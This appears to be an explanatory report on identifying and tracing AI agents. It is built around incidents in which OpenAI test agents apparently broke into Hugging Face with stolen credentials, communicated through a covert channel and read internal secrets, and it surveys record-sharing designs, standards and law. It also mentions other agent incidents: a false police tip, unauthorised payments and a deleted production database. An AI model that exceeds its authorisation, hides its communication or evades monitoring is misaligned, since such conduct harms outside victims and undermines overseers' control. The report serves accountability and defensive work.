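A signed agent ID could have cut the time needed to identify the agents at Hugging Face from days to minutes, but they used other people's credentials and worked through another company's machine. A signature is more useful if an agent's traffic leaves through a gateway that the agent's operator controls, because the gateway can sign every request without the agent's cooperation. If the Medicare agent used such a route, a signature could have led the portal's operator to OpenAI in June. A complete delegation chain would have added little in the Hugging Face case, because it would have led to an employee who authorised a test, and nobody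 at OpenAI had authorised the break-in.

More telemetry wouldn't have corrected OpenAI's response to the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. On-call staff knew about the message board in June, but OpenAI says the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in July. Hugging Face may have had a similar problem. *The agent was cheating on a test*, a blog post by the security company Anzenna, says that Hugging Face's software combined several weak signals into a clear warning but didn't raise its priority, so the warning never reached anyone on call. Hugging Face's first post is consistent with this. The breach took place over a weekend, and the post's list of improvements includes alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

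Shared records might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the match. Hugging Face's 16 July post contained no hostnames, account names or fingerprints of stolen credentials, so OpenAI had nothing specific to search for. Even a match that same day would have come after the intrusion ended.

Run-time checks had the best chance of preventing the breach. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand. No outside reviewer has confirmed this, and Greenblatt says the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

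The staff who received an alert on 27 June let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If they had followed that rule in June, the test would probably have stopped two weeks before the breach. The pause would also have had to last until OpenAI understood the problem, since it resumed the tests two days after the July shutdown.

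In the Medicare portal case and in Anthropic's evaluations, a check at the network boundary could have blocked requests to any system not on an approved list. The check would have failed if an agent had found a way round it, or if the misconfiguration had put a real organisation on the list. Checks made after an agent has opened a file cannot undo that access.

### Four ways to share records

Better sharing could help companies identify an operator, warn each other, or spot a pattern that no single victim would notice, all in less time. The table compares four designs. The timings for the last two are what such systems could achieve, not measurements.

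| Design | Data sent | Recipient | Timing | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral exchange | Log extracts and identifiers from one incident | The other organisation involved | After one side suspects a connection | Shared credentials, hostnames, accounts or order numbers |
| Incident database | A report with some standard fields | The database's operator, then its members or the public | Days to months after the event | Usually the product or developer, and exact identifiers if the report includes them |
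| Central observatory | A continuous stream of selected events | A central body | Seconds to hours | A common agent ID, or similar events at several organisations |
| Queries to record-holders | A question, followed by a short answer | Every participating organisation | Minutes, once someone knows what to ask | Protected fingerprints of exact identifiers |

### Bilateral exchange

The match of 20 July shows how little data two companies may need to link their investigations. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it had also found the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The shared credentials alone were only suggestive, since two separate attackers could have stolen them. The credentials,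 hostname and account together made coincidence much less likely.

Bilateral exchange limits what each side reveals, but a company has to know whom to contact. Hugging Face didn't know in July, and OpenAI's enquiry as a customer didn't reveal the connection. Agreeing on contacts beforehand works for regular partners, such as Alice's employer and its suppliers, who could use the same channel to reconcile their logs. It doesn't scale to everyone an agent might reach. Among n organisations, the number of separate agreements is:

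n(n − 1) / 2

For 1,000 organisations, that is 499,500.

Trade secrecy is another obstacle, because transcripts can reveal how a developer trains its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase some of the rest. METR also replaced part of one agent's name, which would make it harder for an outsider to find that agent in another company's logs. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

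With Merkle proofs, a company can disclose selected log entries and withhold the rest, but it still decides which entries are relevant. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the activity in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. After METR pointed out gaps in the data in its second private report, OpenAI invited the investigators back and provided a fuller set, but some activity was still missing.

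In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right to the records wouldn't have to weigh that risk. METR stands by its conclusions, and it took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

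### A common incident database

An incident database is more useful for spreading lessons than for identifying an attacker. If OpenAI had reported in May or June that agents were using a package service to communicate, other developers could have checked their own services. Hugging Face could also have watched for unusual activity from accounts whose credentials had leaked.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw largely on press reports, so an event usually has to become public before it appears there. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, many of which a database based on press reports would probably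 miss.

Companies have reasons not to report incidents voluntarily, including the risk of prosecution. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Whether or not such a case would succeed, a lawyer would hesitate to let a client publish a detailed account of a break-in by its own agents. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

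Aviation offers two partial solutions. NASA runs a confidential reporting system that removes names, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. US law also keeps the NTSB's findings on an accident's probable cause out of lawsuits for damages. Similar protection could encourage AI developers to report near misses, such as the alert of 27 June.

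This kind of protection makes investigators' work harder. Hugging Face needed the operator's name, which an anonymised report would have left out. A database could keep the name in a restricted section and pass it only to victims, but then whoever ran the database would hold sensitive evidence about every participating company. Legal immunity would also be hard to justify for a developer that knew about a breach and waited weeks to tell the victim. A sensible rule would protect the report but leave the victim free to claim compensation using other evidence.

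The number of entries would also be a poor measure of safety. If one developer reported ten incidents and another two, the first might have less safe agents, more agents or better monitoring. To compare them, an analyst would need to know how much each developer's agents were used and how hard each developer looked for problems.

### A central observatory

The Cloud Security Alliance has proposed a central observatory for agent activity. Unlike an incident database, it wouldn't depend on someone recognising an incident first.

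Sharing records could help expose the supplier's agent that adds 2% to every invoice. On a €5,000 order, Alice's employer might overlook an extra €100 or assume it was a handling fee. If 50 customers sent the agreed price and the final charge to an observatory, software could find the same surcharge in all 50 sets of records and link it to one agent, even if no customer had suspected anything.

Matching is easy if every stream includes the same verified agent ID. Without one, the observatory has to compare times, hostnames or patterns of behaviour, and large numbers of comparisons produce false matches. Suppose it looks for the agent behind a breach among 2 million other agents, and its software wrongly matches one unrelated agent in 100,000:

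2,000,000 / 100,000 = 20 false matches

Even if the software also found the right agent, an investigator would have 21 candidates. Behaviour can still provide leads. Experts who reviewed Wiedermann-Moeller's findings considered the activity of 13 May consistent with earlier conduct by OpenAI's agents. But on 16 July, Hugging Face had recognised only that the attacker resembled an automated security-research system. That description could fit agents from many operators, particularly if they used the same model.

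The most immediate objection to a constant stream is that prompts contain personal data. A company can minimise what it sends by keeping the full text and sharing only structured fields, such as the agreed price and the final charge. Those fields would be enough to find the surcharge, but METR needed messages and reasoning to explain why the agents acted as they did at Hugging Face.

Employers could also use the stream to monitor employees. If one assistant works only for Alice, its activity reveals when she starts work, how many orders she handles and how quickly she approves them. Removing her name isn't enough, because her employer knows which assistant is hers. Changing the assistant's ID regularly wouldn't protect her either if her employer kept the record that links the IDs. The employer's agreement with staff would therefore have to forbid using the data to assess their performance.

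Companies would also have commercial objections. Order data could reveal a buyer's prices, suppliers and shortages, and competitors that exchange current prices may break competition law. Sending price ranges instead of exact amounts would reduce the risk, but the observatory would miss the surcharge if €5,000 and €5,100 fell in the same range. The observatory could also withhold any result based on fewer than, say, ten organisations. This would protect individual companies in published statistics, but it would also hide a hijacked agent that had attacked only one company.

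An observatory that held all these streams could learn which agents were gaining customers, and its risk ratings might determine which ones companies would deal with. If large agent developers funded or controlled it, smaller ones would have reason to distrust its ratings. It would also attract attackers, and a successful attack could expose many companies at once. According to Axios, the agents in the July incident also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

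An independent board, short retention and outside audits would limit some of these dangers. The streams could also be divided among several regional or industry observatories, so that no single body held everything. Investigators would then have to match records across observatories, which is the problem the central one was meant to solve. Short retention would also hinder investigators, since an observatory that deleted events after 30 days would have had no June records left when OpenAI learned of the Medicare access in August.

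### Queries that leave records with their holders

Each company can instead keep its own records and answer narrow questions about them. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have asked every participating AI developer whether its agents' records contained a particular stolen credential. Only the developer with a match would have needed to follow up.

Hugging Face wouldn't want to expose the credential again by sending it, but it could send a hash instead. A credential is normally a long random string, so nobody can work it out from the hash by guessing. Other identifiers are easier to guess. The older internet address format, which is still common, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match.

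Private set intersection solves this problem by letting two parties find the items that their lists share without exchanging the lists. One version works like this:

1. Both companies agree on a large prime number p and a method, H, for turning any identifier into a suitable number. Hugging Face chooses a secret number a, and OpenAI chooses a secret number b.
2. For each identifier x on its list, Hugging Face sends H(x)ᵃ mod p, the remainder when H(x)ᵃ is divided by p.
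3. OpenAI raises each number it receives to the power b, again takes the remainder, and returns the results in the same order. It also sends H(y)ᵇ mod p for each identifier y on its own list.
4. Hugging Face raises OpenAI's numbers to the power a and compares the two sets of results.

If x and y are the same identifier, the results match, because the order of the two powers doesn't matter:

(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ (mod p)

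In a toy example with p = 23, H(x) = 4, a = 3 and b = 5, Hugging Face sends 18 and OpenAI turns it into 3. OpenAI sends 12 for the same identifier, and Hugging Face also turns that into 3. Real systems use numbers too large for anyone to recover the secrets by trial and error. If both sides follow the procedure, Hugging Face learns which of its identifiers OpenAI also has and how long OpenAI's list is, but not what else is on it.

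This is better suited than an observatory to identifying an unknown operator in a case like the July breach. It needs no permanent central store of prompts or prices, and the two companies know to begin a bilateral exchange when they find a match. It also fits how Hugging Face handled its evidence. After commercial models refused to process the attack data, the company analysed the logs with a model on its own computers, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

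However, a query can find only what the other company has already indexed. OpenAI found the matching credentials on 20 July, after its own alert led it to the outside account. A query on 16 July would have returned no match unless OpenAI's query system had automatically collected hostnames and credentials from agents' messages and files. Exact matching would also miss an identifier that an agent had changed or a name it had made up for itself.

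Participants could misuse the system to test guesses about one another's records, for instance by asking each supplier about a list of likely customers. Query limits and a log of who asked what would make this harder. The log would itself be sensitive, because frequent queries from one company suggest that it has had a breach.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. A match is close to an admission that a company's agent was involved, so a company could be tempted to leave incriminating entries out of its list. Cryptography hides the unmatched items but can't show that the list is complete. Members could agree in advance to answer automatically and be audited, though their lawyers would have less time to review a match. Even then, a company outside the system would never answer, so the victim couldn't tell whether that company's agent was involved.

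When each company holds its own records, every investigation also depends on each company's deletion rules. By 10 September, any June activity on the Medicare portal was between 72 and 101 days old. If the portal's operator had kept its logs for only 60 days, it would have had none from June to compare with OpenAI's account. A company that joins a query system should therefore keep a small index of identifiers for at least a year, even if it deletes the prompts much sooner.

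## Who sets the standards and who could enforce them

Alice's employer can keep an index of identifiers for a year, but it can't make its suppliers do the same. The organisations that write standards for agents can't either, because nearly everything they publish is voluntary. A standard becomes binding only when a law, a contract or a powerful trading partner requires it.

### Published standards, drafts and industry specifications

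A published standard has a fixed text that its organisation has reviewed and approved, so companies can build to it without coordinating with each other. A draft can change or lapse. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* cites a draft on agent authentication by Kasselman and colleagues, but labels it an individual draft and not an IETF standard. A specification from a vendor or an industry group can be stable and popular, as MCP is, but its owners decide when it changes and who has a say in the changes.

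| Function | Item | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and delegation | OAuth token exchange, DPoP and Rich Authorization Requests | Published IETF standards |
| Identity and delegation | Identity chaining between organisations | Approved at the IETF by June 2026 |
| Identity and delegation | Transaction Tokens | IETF working-group draft, August 2026 |
| Identity and delegation | Kasselman and colleagues' draft for agents | Individual draft, third revision |
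| Telemetry | OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions | In development, with no official release by 21 August 2026 |
| Enforcement | AuthZEN 1.0 | Published OpenID Foundation standard, January 2026 |
| Enforcement | Coalition for Secure AI's paper on agent access | Industry guidance, version 1.0, March 2026 |
| Enforcement | Cloud Security Alliance's AARM | Industry specification |
| Tools and messages | MCP and A2A | Industry specifications, July and March 2026 |

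The general-purpose standards are mostly finished, but those written for agents mostly aren't. A community group at the OpenID Foundation said in its March reply to a NIST request for information that people who deploy agents expect detailed results from identity systems that are still maturing (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

Formal standards cover enforcement the least. AuthZEN specifies only the request an enforcement point sends and the response it receives. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) comes from an industry group's project on secure design patterns, so its advice is not binding on companies.

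AARM, short for Autonomous Action Runtime Management, describes a whole enforcement system that intercepts an agent's action before it runs, evaluates it against the company's policy in light of earlier actions in the session, and keeps a tamper-evident receipt. This would suit the order that reached €6,200 through three permitted calls. AARM also sets minimum requirements for products that claim to follow it, which could help buyers compare vendors, though someone independent would still need to check those claims.

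### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST doesn't regulate companies, but its guidance often ends up in contracts and other bodies' standards. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example systems from commercial products. On 5 February 2026 the centre published a concept paper for a project on agents and invited comments until 2 April.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and convey its intent, and how a company could tie the agent's actions to a human's authorisation. They listed six candidate standards: MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE, SCIM, OpenID Connect and Next Generation Access Control. OpenID Connect carries proof of a user's login. Next Generation Access Control represents access rules as a graph of users, objects and their attributes,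 and can change the rules when an event occurs.

None of the six defines a common record of what an agent did, although logging is one of the project's five areas of interest. The paper also limited the first phase to agents inside companies and left external agents from untrusted sources for later. The first phase would therefore cover Alice's assistant and sub-agent, but not the agent of a supplier new to the manufacturer, where attribution is hardest.

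The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk description (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's August post drew on those comments and argued mainly that agents are repeating old identity mistakes, such as shared passwords, long-lived keys and broad access, and that companies can already fix many of them with existing standards. NIST also warned that agents running on an employee's own computer under that employee's account can do whatever the employee can and are hard to include in a central registry.

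Some readers disagreed in the comments. One, from the company Hushmesh, argued that an agent inherits every weakness of the organisation that runs it, including its administrators and its handling of keys. A supplier that accepts the manufacturer's sub-agent therefore has to trust all of these, and each company in the chain adds more. Hushmesh has an interest in the argument because it is developing an alternative, but the point still holds for the third hop, where the supplier can't inspect the manufacturer's systems.

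Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports similar doubts from a group that has no product of this kind. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry body, set out to extend its existing risk framework to agents but concluded that they needed a separate one. It identified risks such as "identity drift", in which an agent gains capabilities while its permissions and level of trust stay the same. But new risks don't necessarily require new protocols. The manufacturer could deal with drift by reviewing the assistant's permissions whenever the vendor changes its model.

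### The ten design tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten tenets. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as a set of combined requirements rather than under ten separate headings. The table follows that summary and matches each requirement with standards from NIST's earlier publications.

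| Requirement | Closest existing standard | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own accountable identity | SPIFFE and OAuth | NIST says consumer services may be unable to tell an agent from its user, and that work on authenticators for agents is at an early stage |
| The identity leads back to whoever launched the agent | OAuth, which can name both user and agent | No settled format for a chain that crosses several companies |
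| The agent has only the access it needs | Rich Authorization Requests and Next Generation Access Control | NIST says broad entitlements persist even after companies adopt modern systems |
| Access is temporary and revocable | Short-lived OAuth and SPIFFE credentials, with SCIM for removing identities | Revoking one token may not cancel those derived from it |
| Delegation preserves limits | Transaction Tokens | Still a draft, and valid in only one trust domain |
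| People decide when the stakes are high | CIBA for the request itself | NIST says there may be no standard for balancing security with usability |
| Permissions are separate from the agent's own decisions | AuthZEN | It standardises the exchange, not the rules |
| The agent can't alter the record of its actions | None among the candidates | No agreed contents or proof of completeness |

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. They best cover the requirements a company can meet alone, such as giving an agent its own short-lived credential. They cover record-keeping least well, because hash chains make tampering visible but no standard on NIST's list specifies what the entries should contain.

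NIST intends companies to combine the tenets. For example, stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy and predictable access decisions. A company that adopted only delegation would know whose authority an agent had misused, but might not prevent the misuse.

The tenets are design goals and don't include a test that a product can pass or fail. They also cover consumer uses, which the February paper left for later. NIST plans demonstrations in both settings, followed by a practice guide with example systems and build details. That guide will probably be more useful to Alice's employer than the tenets, because an engineer could copy a working configuration.

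On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. This appears to be the same document that NIST recommended in draft form in its August post.

### Government guidance on agents and incidents

NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026. US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", as a September executive order requires. The document's ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government.

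The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection therefore counts as instructed. If the sub-agent bought marine bearings because of hidden text on the supplier's page, that would not primarily be a control incident. The sub-agent exceeding Alice's limit on its own initiative could be a control incident, because the examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

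Distinguishing an attack from an agent's own misbehaviour helps in deciding what to repair, since the two call for different remedies. The distinction is hard to apply when reporting an incident because the cause may still be unknown when the money disappears. The manufacturer should therefore preserve the same evidence in both cases and classify the incident later.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that the practices neglect the companies that agents break into. The article, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions at four AI developers between July and October. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. The monitoring practice covers the model, harness, host and network, but leaves out identity systems and access tokens, where a victim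 would find independent evidence.

The criticism of the monitoring layers is fair, because the Hugging Face investigation depended on stolen credentials found in both companies' records. The broader complaint is less fair, since three of the ten practices concern affected parties, the government and the public. Mitiga also has a commercial interest in how much companies monitor. But victims can't rely on voluntary practices, and the article lists several long delays. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

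NIST has longer-term plans for the records. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST will update its main incident-response guide and may add telemetry, provenance and forensic evidence to its log-management guide. Separate work could define common concepts for tracing what AI systems do. Although still only planned, this comes closer to providing the missing record format than the identity project does.

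Six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States have also issued joint guidance on agents. TechInformed reports that it covers five categories of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. On accountability, GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* explains that the design of these systems can obscure the reasoning behind an action, so even a record of every tool call might not show why an agent chose one supplier over another.

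Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for the corporate governance of AI agents in January 2026. It advises companies to limit an agent's powers before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life and inform its users. The Singapore Consensus, first drawn up by an international group of researchers in 2025, sets priorities for safety research, including ways to monitor and control deployed systems. It may influence which auditing methods get funding, but it doesn't require companies to keep logs.

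### What the law requires companies to log

The EU AI Act contains the clearest logging duties. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes, and support monitoring by the provider that sells the system and the deployer that uses it. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise.

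These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into certain regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The Act's logging duties don't mention an AI agent, a delegation chain or an authorising human. The closest provision covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must identify the people who verified a match, but verifying a result isn't the same as authorising the task. For other high-risk systems, a company could arguably comply with a log that recorded every event under one shared service account, provided the log still served the Act's purposes.

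Alice's order would probably fall outside these duties because buying bearings isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The duties depend on what a system is used for, so an agent that can spend a manufacturer's money may face no logging duty under the Act, even though a much simpler program that ranks the same company's job applicants would be covered.

The six-month minimum would still have helped in cases like those of 2026, because it is longer than the 72 days that the false police tip went unnoticed and the roughly four months that Google took. But it applies only to logs of high-risk systems, and an investigator would also need records from the organisation the agent entered.

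US state rules apply to agents less directly. In 2025, California's privacy regulator approved regulations that require annual cybersecurity audits at certain companies that handle large amounts of personal information. The first reports, from companies with annual revenue above $100 million, are due in April 2028. Auditors examine areas such as account management, access controls and logs, so an audit would cover an agent with access to customer records. The rules don't require the auditor to trace the agent's actions to a person.

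A separate California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It doesn't require an independent audit, and it puts no duty on Alice's employer for using an agent built on such a model.

### Five levers for adoption

Without a specific legal duty, companies need some other reason to adopt standards that mainly benefit the people they deal with. The table compares five such reasons.

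| Lever | Who applies it | Effect on Alice's employer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | A large customer | It must trace its agents' actions to win a contract | It reaches only companies that want the contract |
| Certification | An auditor | It can show customers a certificate | The agent may change after the audit |
| Insurance | An insurer | It pays less, or gets cover only if it keeps records | Insurers have little data on losses |
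| Liability | A court | It pays for harm it can't show that others caused | The pressure comes after the harm |
| Platform access | A payment service or marketplace | Its agents can't pay without valid credentials | The platform chooses the rules |

Buyers can make voluntary guidance binding through their contracts, without a new law covering every company. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security guide. Alice's employer, a manufacturer, could do something similar on a small scale with a supply contract that requires a verified agent identity, logs kept for a year and an answer to any query within two working days. A large supplier might refuse, since one order for €5,000 gives the manufacturer little bargaining power.

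Certification makes suppliers easier to compare. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced AIUC-1 in 2025 as a certification standard for agents, covering areas including security, safety, reliability and accountability. The company links certification to insurance. This could encourage careful checks if the certifier loses money when an agent it certified fails, but a company that earns fees from certification also has a reason to pass its customers. Buyers should ask who bears the loss, and whether the auditor traced an agent's action or only read the supplier's policies.

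An insurer has its own reason to want traceable agents, because it needs to know whether a loss is covered and who it could recover the money from. But the manufacturer will probably decline a €3,000 discount if the required records cost €20,000 a year to keep. Refusing to cover untraceable payments would be a much stronger incentive.

Liability can also encourage companies to keep good records, since a company with a complete chain of records can show what its own agents did. But it can discourage record-keeping if lawyers expect the records to help a claimant. A rule that counted missing records against the company that should have kept them would reduce the incentive not to keep them.

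Platform access would probably work fastest for Alice's order. Card networks already impose a common security standard on merchants through contracts, and a payment service could similarly refuse any agent request that lacked a signed mandate. The supplier would have to adapt or lose the sale. But the same power could make one payment company's credentials compulsory across an industry, which is the danger critics see in Cloudflare's role on the web. South also notes that some agents operate web pages directly, and checks at programming interfaces would miss them.

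### Waiting for better standards or acting early

The case for waiting is strongest for record formats. OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing, so a law that required today's field names might lock in flaws such as the ambiguous agent ID and force companies to rebuild their systems later. The cost would be harder for small companies to afford, because much of the engineering costs the same however many agents a company runs.

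The case for acting early is that a complete chain depends on everyone in it. Suppose the manufacturer, the supplier and the payment service each adopt compatible records with probability p, independently of one another. The chance that all three have done so is:

p³

If half of companies adopt them, only 12.5% of such chains will be complete. At 80% adoption, the figure is still about 51%. This calculation assumes that companies decide independently, when in practice a large customer can get its suppliers to adopt them too. But it shows why an early adopter may gain little, so each company could reasonably wait for the others.

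IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident involving exposed data, disruption or financial loss. The figure doesn't show how serious the incidents were or whether better attribution would have prevented them. In one case from May, an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a production database and its backups after running into mismatched credentials. According to PocketOS's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands, so tighter permissions would have helped more than a better log.

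David Soto, head of information security at the security company Trellix, calls the US government's efforts "barely starting". He wants the government to amend existing rules to explain how they apply to agents. This would be quicker than writing a separate law, and a bank or hospital would keep its current regulator. It would do less for a manufacturer in an industry with no existing rules to amend.

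Companies can use finished standards without waiting for a mandate. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test in which an enterprise assistant was supposed to file access requests but tried to change a permission directly. The article's remedy is to record the agent, the user's account, the resource and one permitted action, then accept a matching request only once. For high-risk requests, the user confirms with something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey. Token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests can supply parts of this.

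Vendor lock-in is a risk under both approaches. If a law required a format that only a few products supported, companies would have to buy those products. If governments waited too long, each large vendor could build its own agent registry and log format, making it expensive for customers to leave. If Alice's employer changed vendors and its old agent IDs could be looked up only in the previous vendor's registry, it might still have all its logs but be unable to tell which agent made a disputed payment.

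A mandate could specify a result instead of a format. For payments above a set amount, a company might have to identify the agent instance, its own part of the delegation chain and the authorising human within 48 hours of a valid request. An auditor could test this by picking ten past payments and asking the company to trace them. The rule should also require vendors to export identities, delegations and logs in a documented format, so that a customer can still answer requests after leaving a vendor.
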